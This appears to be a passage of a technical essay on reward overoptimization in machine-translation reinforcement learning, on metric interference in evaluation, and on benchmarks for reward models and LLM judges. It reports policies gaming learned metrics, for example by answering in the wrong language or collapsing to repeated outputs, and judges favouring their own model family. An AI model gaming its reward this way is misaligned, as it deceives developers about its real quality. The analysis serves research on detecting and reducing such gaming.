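With MetricX as the only reward, the policy almost stopped producing output in the requested languages. Adding the language check fixed that, but spBLEU was still below the starting model's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to added material. That can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs were slightly shorter than the starting model's (the references averaged 62 tokens). The policy trained with MetricX and the language check scored slightly higher than the full one (71.9 against 71.3) on a version of xCOMET that gives wrong-language outputs the lowest score.

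The disagreement may arise because xCOMET overrates the same errors as MetricX, or because word matching produces more literal translations, which score higher on spBLEU. Raising the weight of F from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU on validation data from 12.9 to 19.7 and made the MetricX score worse, which fits both explanations. Human ratings of the two policies could settle the question, but Liu and colleagues collected ratings only for the policy trained with the full reward.

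Annotators preferred the WALAR-trained model to the starting model in 42% of comparisons from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and rated 34% as ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred it in 51% and rated 39% as ties. The average score given by Gemini 3 Flash, which judged translations using a reference, rose from 57 to 67. These results support the improvement over the starting model well, but the contribution of word matching is less certain.

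### Mixing metrics in the reward

If only one part of a mixed reward overrates an error, that error raises the total reward less. Yan and colleagues tried mixed rewards on the English-to-German system that had collapsed. In one run they combined BLEURT with BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of the translation and reference. In another they combined it with COMET. Both mixtures prevented the collapse. To check for repeated outputs, they calculated the entropy of the translations, which was 6.6 bits for BLEURT alone and 11.55 for either mixture. The maximum for 3,003 sentences is log₂ 3003 = 11.55, so practically every translation from the mixtures was different.

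Several recent systems combine a learned metric with word or character overlap. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models that reason before they translate. When they used only COMET or COMETKiwi as the reward, BLEU fell quickly during training. They report that the model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. When they added BLEU to COMET, both scores rose.

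That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Shu and colleagues saw BLEU fall by eight points without a clear loss of quality, so a fall in BLEU alone doesn't prove that the model exploited the quality estimator. And once BLEU is part of the reward, a rise in BLEU isn't independent evidence of improvement.

*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had a policy translate a sentence and then revise its own translation. For English to Finnish, the reward was COMETKiwi plus chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, with −1 for outputs that repeated themselves or ran too long. On WMT's 2024 test set, the 8-billion-parameter model's xCOMET score rose from 58.2 to 76.5. MT-R1-Zero, a 2025 method that uses BLEU and COMET as the reward, reached 69.8 with the same amount of data. But xCOMET belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi, so it may share some of the reward's errors. The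 score on chrF++, which was also part of the reward, rose less, from 45.9 to 49.0.

BLEU and chrF++ require references, so using them gives up the main advantage of a QE reward. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) avoids references by averaging COMETKiwi with LaBSE, an encoder that compares the meanings of the source and the translation. The two scores correlated at only 0.53 on 5,060 ordinary translations, which the paper presents as evidence that they complement each other. They do measure partly different things, but for a reward it matters whether they overrate the same bad outputs. LaBSE is meant to catch fluent translations that change the meaning, but it might miss a translation into the wrong language, and it would give an exact copy of the source a perfect similarity score.

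### The same curve in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) is the standard study of overoptimization in language models. Measuring true quality throughout training would have required too many human ratings, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy and could compare the proxy's score with the gold score at every stage.

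They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's outputs, where π₀ is the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for eight samples and 5.9 for a thousand. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

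reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β determines how quickly the gain disappears. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. At d = 5 the gain is zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was at the start.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

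Gao and colleagues separate two causes that correspond roughly to the random and systematic errors in the section on single translations. Independent, normally distributed noise makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy's, but doesn't make it fall. When the true score does fall, they mainly suspect the proxy's behaviour on outputs unlike its training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length. The invented whisky rules and the hotel reviews fit this second cause.

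Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' answers, though a quadratic in d fits about as well. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length was only one of several shortcuts.

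Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that the safe distance should grow with the logarithm of the data. If data is the limiting factor, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 25%.

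These curves don't transfer directly to translation. Yan and colleagues and He and colleagues plotted quality against training steps or reward, so we can't place their collapses on the KL scale. The gold model is a neural network similar to its proxies, so it probably shares some of their errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out mistakes in the human labels.

### Which remedies need a known failure

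Penalties work only for failures that a developer can describe and a program can detect. He and colleagues used a crude length rule that accepted only the most common half of the length ratios in their training data. It rejected many good translations, but this was tolerable because they had eight candidates to choose from. If each candidate independently has a 50% chance of passing, all eight fail only 0.4% of the time. The length rule is harder to reuse for an assistant, whose answers have no comparable standard length. Language identification is easier to reuse, although it is unreliable for languages with very little data.

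The wrong-language failure arose partly because r(x, y) had no input for the requested language. Giving the estimator that information would be a more general solution than a penalty. A reward model has the same problem if it scores an answer without receiving the developer's instructions to the assistant as input, and more preference data cannot fix it.

The parts of a mixed reward must fail in different ways, but its designer doesn't need to know the exact failure. BLEURT and COMET use different pretrained encoders, and combining them worked. Combining COMET-QE with COMET would probably have been less useful, because COMET's average score rose during the collapse. Yan and colleagues warn that a defect shared by all the metrics would stay hidden. For assistants, Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization. Exact tests can provide a more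 independent signal for code or mathematics, but open-ended answers have no equivalent of BLEU.

Yan and colleagues also stopped the collapse by continuing to train on human translations alongside the metric. With 40% to 60% of the weight on the metric, scores on the learned metrics rose and scores on the others stayed stable. This method needs good examples but no list of failures, so it should transfer to any task for which people have written good answers.

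A penalty on the KL divergence is similarly general but doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. If its weight is β (unrelated to the β above), the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In the whisky example, the invented rules scored 2.76 points above the correct translation. With β = 1, training would multiply their likelihood relative to the correct translation by 16, and with β = 0.5, by 250. A real improvement worth 2.76 points would get the same boost. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

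WALAR's experiments used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01, and training against MetricX alone still taught the policy to respond in the wrong language. Even a tight limit on KL divergence might not have prevented this, because the starting model already used the wrong language in 7.7% of outputs. If that rate were the same for every source, a policy that always used the wrong language but otherwise behaved as before would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.077), or about 2.6, from the starting model. Best-of-n selection with 35 samples produces about the same divergence. A KL limit therefore protects much less against the starting model's common mistakes than against outputs it almost never produces.

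Early stopping requires a metric that shows the decline. He and colleagues could have used BLEURT for this, but not COMET. In their most severe case, BLEURT fell from the start of training, so there was no good point to stop once training had begun.

Retraining the estimator is the most promising remedy for unknown failures. People rate the policy's latest outputs, and the estimator learns from the new errors they notice. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gain, where β is again the coefficient in their curve. They assume that α and β are the same at every stage, and they didn't test the prediction. The translation studies in this section all kept their estimators fixed.

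Adding known failures to the training data in advance can only partly replace collecting ratings of the trained policy's outputs. MetricX-24 was trained on artificial examples of fluent but unrelated translations, yet it still overrated text in the wrong language. Within a few rounds, the policy's outputs would have included that error, and any bilingual rater would have marked it. But an assistant's policy may learn errors that raters can't see, such as confident false claims, and retraining on their ratings would then reinforce those errors.

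## Evaluating a system with the metric it was tuned on

A metric can distort an evaluation even if nobody trains a model on its scores. Many developers sample several translations of each source text and keep the one with the highest metric score. If they then report the average score on that same metric, part of the gain comes from translations whose scores are too high for their quality.

### Choosing among candidates

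Reranking candidates by their QE scores is a form of best-of-n selection. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can instead use a metric that needs a reference, even for a sentence nobody has translated before. It uses the other candidates as stand-in references and picks the candidate that is most similar to them on average:

ŷ = argmax over y of the average of u(y, y′), taken over all other candidates y′

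Here u(y, y′) is the metric's score for y when y′ is the reference. "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss. If the candidates are a representative sample of the translations to which the model assigns high probability, the chosen translation has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a system produces three translations of the Italian sentence about the postponed meeting:

- A: "Thursday's meeting has been postponed because the director is ill."
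- B: "The meeting on Thursday was postponed because the director is sick."
- C: "Thursday's meeting has been cancelled because the director is ill."

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | – | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 |

MBR picks A and rejects C, which has the mistranslation. But if B also contained "cancelled", its similarity to C might be 0.85 and its similarity to A only 0.60. C would then have the highest average and MBR would pick it, since MBR keeps an error that most candidates share.

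*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies in which people preferred translations chosen with quality metrics to a model's ordinary output. In one of them, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), Freitag, Grangier and colleagues chose translations using minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with BLEURT. Human raters preferred these translations, although they scored lower on BLEU and had lower probability under the translation model.

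MBR also exposes a metric's weaknesses. Amrhein and Sennrich used it in 2022 and found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. If one candidate has "15 delegates" and another has "16 delegates", such a metric scores them almost equally, so small differences in wording determine which one the system outputs. Extra training on artificial examples of these errors did not fully solve the problem.

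Newer rerankers use LLM judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* tests QE metrics and LLM judges against human scores from 2025. For each of 198 English texts, the researchers took eight Chinese translations by different systems and checked how often an evaluator's first choice was also the annotators' favourite. Random guessing would pick the favourite about 12.5% of the time. The best QE metric, a version of MetricX-24, picked it 18.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4, comparing the translations in pairs, picked it 22.2% of the time. For Russian, MetricX-24 reached 17.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 37%.

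The researchers conclude that QE metrics "completely fail" at this task. But some systems in the pool had already used such metrics in training or reranking, so their remaining errors were probably ones these metrics tend to miss. Choosing among samples from a single untuned model may be easier.

The same work compares ways of generating candidates, using COMETKiwi to rerank the candidates and COMET and MetricX to score the results. This is reasonable for comparing two methods that both rerank with COMETKiwi. But it gives both methods an unfair advantage over one without reranking, because COMET and COMETKiwi have similar designs and training data.

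### When the metric shapes the output

Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference. They distinguish direct interference, in which a metric is used to choose the outputs, from indirect interference, in which it influences the model's parameters through training data or rewards.

To study the indirect kind, they fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. In one run they chose the examples at random, and in each of the other three they chose the examples that a particular QE metric scored highest. The table shows English-to-Chinese results on WMT's 2023 test set. For MetricX, lower is better.

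| Examples chosen by | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| COMETKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

Each QE metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, so the QE metrics can't show which filter is best. But it is fairly safe to conclude that any of these filters beats random selection, since all four metrics in the table show this.

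Direct interference had a stronger effect. The researchers took 20 samples per source text from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized for translation, and chose one by MBR. They compared the chosen translations with those from greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token.

| English to Chinese | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
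| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised their COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered their BLEU score by more than four. According to an earlier study that matched score gains with human preferences, people should prefer a system with that COMET gain more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is too high here, because interference inflates the gain.

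The LLM judges Prometheus 2 and InstructScore behaved the same way on Chinese-to-English translation. Selecting with Prometheus raised the average Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Selecting with InstructScore also raised its own score and lowered COMET and chrF.

These averages don't show whether COMET scores the new translations too high or BLEU scores them too low, so Pombal and colleagues looked at individual segments. They compared greedy translations by the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with those by a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that no metric had influenced. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When they compared greedy decoding with COMET-based MBR, the two metrics still agreed on about 63%. But on about a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell, and these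 segments caused the disagreement between the averages. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average.

MBR with BLEURT shifted the relation between COMET and chrF in the same direction, but by less. The average COMET score fell slightly, though by less than the drop in chrF would normally imply. A developer who selected with BLEURT and evaluated with COMET would therefore still get an inflated result.

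Human scores from WMT's 2024 evaluation support this interpretation. The 70-billion-parameter Tower system had used COMET for MBR, while GPT-4 had not. Pombal and colleagues compared each with four other systems that had not used COMET. For the same lead in human scores, Tower's lead in COMET was larger than GPT-4's. Automatic metrics ranked Tower first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not.

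### Estimating the score without interference

MintAdjust, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, needs no new human ratings. It trains a regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on four other metrics: chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. The training examples are translations chosen without COMET. During evaluation, the prediction replaces the real COMET score.

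Suppose COMET gives ordinary translations with a certain combination of chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores an average score of 87. If a translation chosen by MBR has the same four scores but gets 89 from COMET, MintAdjust treats the extra two points as interference and gives it 87.

The researchers tested this on the 2024 data, using all pairs of systems that included Tower. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, averaged over 11 language pairs. The second column of figures covers only comparisons of Tower with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

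| Evaluator | All pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.685 |

Over all pairs, MintAdjust improved on plain COMET by 0.0001. The gain among strong systems was larger, but it was measured on at most 32 pairs, so it could be due to chance.

Changing the inputs improved the results. MintAdjust reached 0.866 with only reference-based metrics as inputs and all the other systems' translations as training examples. That score is probably optimistic, because it was the best of 18 combinations on the same test set. A rescaled average of the same metrics, without any learned correction, reached 0.846.

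COMET did at least as well as the other metrics even though it was used to choose Tower's translations, probably because the other learned metrics share many of its errors. chrF is the least related to COMET and did far worse. An evaluator that wasn't used in tuning is therefore not necessarily better, since it also has to be accurate.

A more basic limitation is that MintAdjust treats whatever the other four metrics can't explain as interference. If tuning produces a real improvement that only COMET can detect, the correction removes it.

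### A winner that people ranked lower

WMT's 2025 competition unintentionally provided a larger test. Before the human evaluation, the organizers published an automatic ranking called AutoRank. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that AutoRank combined several metrics so that no single one would dominate. For most languages, these were MetricX-24, xCOMET, COMETKiwi and the GEMBA prompt with two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The paper warns that some participants had used GEMBA as a reward, and that learned metrics often agree closely with each other.

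The 7-billion-parameter system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on AutoRank in every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 and a larger version of xCOMET as rewards. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters placed it lower. The table gives some of its results for translation from English. The ranks include the human translation where there was one, and a range means the scores don't determine an exact place.

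| Target language | Human rank | Its human score | Best machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT did best in Korean, where it ranked between first and third. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, in the top cluster for 14 of 16 language pairs. But Shy-hunyuan-MT was very good for its size, and it won ten pairs among systems limited to 20 billion parameters and public data. Its training may well have improved its translations and also made AutoRank overstate the improvement.

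The organizers say only that the training signal may explain the discrepancy. Human ratings of the same model before reinforcement learning would have been a proper control. The Bhojpuri result, where AutoRank used only chrF++ and ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT 21st of 35, is a doubtful substitute. AutoRank also used only chrF++ for Maasai, but ranked the system first there, while people ranked it sixth. The Maasai result supports few conclusions, though, because even the best translations scored below 10 out of 100.

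The separate metrics show more than the combined ranking. These are scores for four systems translating into Egyptian Arabic:

| System | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |

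People gave Shy-hunyuan-MT a score of 3.2, but COMETKiwi and xCOMET ranked it far ahead of the other systems. GPT-4.1 ranked it last but still gave it 75, which was much too high. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and people scored one commercial service, ONLINE-B, even lower than Shy-hunyuan-MT, so the main error in Egyptian Arabic was not unique to metric-tuned systems. COMETKiwi's input did not specify which variety the task required, while GPT-4.1's GEMBA prompt named the target language. xCOMET had a human reference in Egyptian Arabic but still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT the highest score.

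AutoRank also influenced which systems people evaluated. The organizers had enough money for about 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight smaller, open systems with the best automatic scores and filled the remaining places with the highest-scoring of the rest. A metric-tuned system could therefore take a place from a better system with lower automatic scores, and the human evaluation could not correct this mistake because it did not include the excluded system.

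### Results without the tuned systems

Lavie and colleagues tested whether metric-tuned systems had also made the metrics look worse. They recalculated the 2025 system-level results using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned with metrics, mainly general language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
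| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, without references | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

COMET-22's agreement with people rose by 0.06, while that of chrF and the strongest LLM judges hardly changed, so chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. This would explain much of chrF's surprising success at ranking systems in 2025, although Lavie and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. It can't explain chrF's success on single segments, because the repeated analysis covered only the system level.

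The translation-only sentinel gained the most, although nobody would knowingly use it as a training target. Shared errors could explain this. The sentinel learned from the same kind of WMT ratings as COMET, so a system tuned on COMET may have learned features that the sentinel also overrates. But removing systems also changes the test in other ways. The remaining systems may differ more in quality, and the removed ones may have produced some of the outputs in the wrong language. The organizers could separate these effects by removing the same number of untuned systems of similar quality and checking whether COMET-22 improves as much.

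It isn't clear whether interference was as strong in 2026. chrF still ranked systems better than COMET-22 in the official results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, but those results don't separate metric-tuned systems from the others, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from tuning.

WMT planned to take its 2026 references from corrected or automatically selected machine translations, which could introduce a new kind of interference. If a metric helps select a reference, a system tuned on that metric is more likely to produce output that resembles it. That system would then have an advantage even on chrF, which isn't trained on ratings.

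### Judges that favour their own relatives

An LLM judge can be related to the system it evaluates even if nobody tuned the system on the judge's scores. Pombal and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, Panickssery et al. and Verga et al., in which judges tended to favour outputs from their own model family.

A high score for a related model doesn't prove such a bias, because the model may deserve it. A simple check is to compare the judge's scores with another model's and with human ratings. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 4.1 points above Command A's. Command A also scored GPT-4.1's translations higher, by 2.6 points, and human raters did so by 3.0. For Czech, GPT-4.1's lead was 7.2 points with itself as judge, 6.0 with Command A and 4.4 with human raters. In both languages, GPT-4.1's lead was larger when it was the judge than when Command A was, but only by 1.2 to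 1.5 points. Even that difference may come from scale, since GPT-4.1 spread its scores more widely.

A newer case, Tencent's judge TransRubric, is harder to interpret. It averages the scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. On the general translation benchmarks in *Hy-MT3*, TransRubric ranks DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first when the model reasons before translating, with 94.1 against 92.1 for the runner-up. GEMBA with an OpenAI model as judge ranks it fourth. This looks like self-preference, but GEMBA's top six are within about one point of each other, so the difference between first and fourth place on GEMBA means little. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks only fifth among comparable systems by TransRubric and sixth by GEMBA. A better test would be to score the same translations again without DeepSeek as a judge.

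The University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry has a similar weakness. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each produced eight translations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose which model's best translation to submit. If Gemini favours its own style, it will choose its own translation too often. Having GPT-5.4 judge the same pairs could show whether this happens.

Training a model on a judge's labels can create a similar relationship between the two, even if they come from different families. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data that the judge or a related model had generated. Using a judge to guide development may have a similar but weaker effect. Tencent built TransRubric partly for that purpose. On WMT's 2026 test set, TransRubric scores the largest Hy-MT3 model 4.0 points above its competitor Index-Translate-35B, while GEMBA scores it 0.5 points below.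 Human ratings could show which judge is more accurate.

### How much an ensemble helps

Researchers often average several evaluators to reduce both kinds of bias. Verga and colleagues recommend a panel of LLM judges to reduce self-preference. Kovacs and colleagues (2024) found that choosing MBR translations with several metrics together agreed better with human judgment than choosing them with one.

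The benefit depends on how closely the members' errors are related. If each of k evaluators has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging four evaluators with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to 25% of a single evaluator's variance, σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance only falls to 70% of σ², and adding more evaluators cannot reduce it below 60%. AutoRank included five scorers, but three were metrics trained on similar human ratings, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's rewards were closely related to the scorers.

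Eisenstein and colleagues found the same limit for reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained ensembles for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat a single reward model. But policies still learned some tricks that every ensemble member scored too highly. A reward-model ensemble should therefore combine different base models and different sources of human judgments, rather than several fine-tuned versions of one model.

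### Choosing an evaluator for a trained policy

An obvious precaution when training a language model with RLHF is to keep one evaluator out of training. Lavie and colleagues advise translation developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that played a part in its training. A reward model should count as having played a part if it was used to filter the training data, choose answers at run time or decide which version of the policy to keep. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good policies, and the held-out evaluator's average score for each has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring policy will appear about 0.9 points better than average because of noise alone, so a final evaluator should score only the policy the developer has already chosen.

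A held-out evaluator can share the reward model's errors even if it has a different name or developer. A second reward model trained on the same preference data, for example, will probably learn the same mistakes from the raters. A high correlation between the two models' scores doesn't show that they share errors, because two accurate evaluators should agree. If their correlations with true quality are a and b and their errors are unrelated, their scores should have a correlation of a × b. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on single translations. If the two metrics were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each would need a correlation of about 0.87 with true quality, which is high but possible.

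A developer can test more directly whether the reward model and the held-out evaluator share errors by collecting two independent human ratings of each answer. The developer puts all scores on the same scale, then subtracts the first person's rating from the reward model's score and the second person's from the evaluator's. If the two differences rise and fall together, the models share errors, or both people share a bias. Using the same person's rating for both would create a false correlation, because that person's random mistakes would appear in both differences. The answers should come from the trained policy, because the two models may agree on ordinary text but make different errors on the policy's new outputs, or the reverse.

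Human evaluation remains necessary, though not for every training run, because a held-out model can't reveal an error it shares with the reward model. If people prefer a new policy 55% of the time, a developer needs about 780 comparisons, excluding ties, for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. The prediction-powered method from the section on agreement can reduce this number. It corrects for a metric's bias, so it works even when the policy was trained on the metric, provided that people rate a random sample of the policy's answers.

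A developer who wants to find out what went wrong should have people read and rate the answers on which the reward model's score rose and the held-out evaluator's fell. In the COMET experiment, about a third of the segments caused the disagreement between metrics, so these answers should reveal the reward model's blind spots sooner than a random sample would. But the ratings can't be used to estimate the policy's average quality, because the developer picked cases where the evaluators disagreed.

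## Testing reward models and LLM judges with these methods

Developers usually rely on benchmark scores to choose a reward model, or a held-out judge to check one. Like WMT's competition for translation metrics, these benchmarks measure how often an evaluator agrees with people or with known correct answers. They differ in which answers they compare and how they treat ties.

### What the benchmarks compare

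Ai2's *RewardBench*, released in 2024, was the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. A reward model gets a point for scoring the chosen answer higher, so random scores would be right half the time.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased requests from real users. In five of its six subsets, the reward model scores one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and must give the correct one the highest score. Reward models do about 20 points worse than on the original, partly because choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. If the errors in the four scores are independent and normally distributed, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly will pick the right answer out of four 78% of the time.

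The sixth subset, Ties, has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Scores of 5 for "red", 4.8 for "green" and 3 for "brown" meet both conditions. Scores of 9, 5 and 4 for the same answers meet only the first, and they would push a policy towards always answering "red".

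*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, written by 20 language models, with users' votes on each pair. The second contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single language model. These prompts come from tests of mathematics, code, general knowledge and similar skills, so a program can mark each answer right or wrong.

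| Test | What it compares | Level | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | A chosen and a rejected answer | Segment | None, by design |
| RewardBench 2, five subsets | One correct and three incorrect answers | Segment | None, by design |
| RewardBench 2, Ties | All right answers with all wrong ones | Segment | Several equally right answers |
| PPE votes, accuracy | Two models' answers | Segment | Leaves out tied votes |
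| PPE votes, rank correlation | 20 language models | System | Rarely matter in averages |
| PPE correctness | 32 answers from one model | Segment | Many answers equally right or wrong |

None of these tests checks whether a score means the same thing for different prompts. Even Ties measures only the score gaps between answers to one question. A developer who filters training data with a fixed threshold therefore can't tell from these benchmarks whether the threshold will work.

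The benchmarks also make small differences look more certain than they are. RewardBench 2 weights its six subsets equally, although one has only 102 prompts and another 160. This gives the top reward model's score of 84.1% a standard error of roughly one point. The runner-up scored 82.1%. WMT would test whether such a difference is significant before putting the two models in separate clusters.

### Is best-of-n accuracy a system-level test?

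Gehrmann argues that picking the best of several answers, as in RewardBench 2, is closer to a system-level test, and that reward-model researchers should report segment-level results instead. This seems mistaken, because RewardBench 2 compares answers to a single prompt and counts every wrong choice, so errors can't cancel out as they do in system averages. In the earlier example with three segments, the metric's system-level accuracy was 100%, but its best-of-two accuracy would be 33%.

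Gehrmann is right that accuracy doesn't measure calibration, but pairwise accuracy for single translations doesn't measure it either. Whether a test compares answers or systems doesn't determine whether it uses the size of the scores.

A reward model could gain points on RewardBench 2 by recognizing a strong language model's style instead of checking the answer. The benchmark's answers come from 20 language models, and stronger models presumably wrote more of the correct ones. The correctness part of PPE prevents this by taking all the answers to a prompt from one model. On its pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the best reward model chose the right one only 69% of the time. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers longer answers, was right 46% of the time overall and 31% on code.

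### Does a better score mean a better trained model?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that few researchers had checked whether a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs predicts how good the trained policy will be. Checking this directly is expensive because it requires training a policy with each reward model and having people rate each policy.

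Frick and colleagues did this for nine reward models. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model then labelled its highest-scoring answer as chosen and the answer at a randomly chosen lower rank as rejected. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs without sampling new answers. They put the nine trained copies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

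The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, compared with 1178 for the starting model. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy would win about 55% of votes against the starting model. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

A reward model's accuracy on single pairs of answers with human votes was the best predictor of the policy's score. Its accuracy in ranking the 20 language models had almost no predictive value. This fits the argument in the section on single translations, since training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Among these nine reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' scores.

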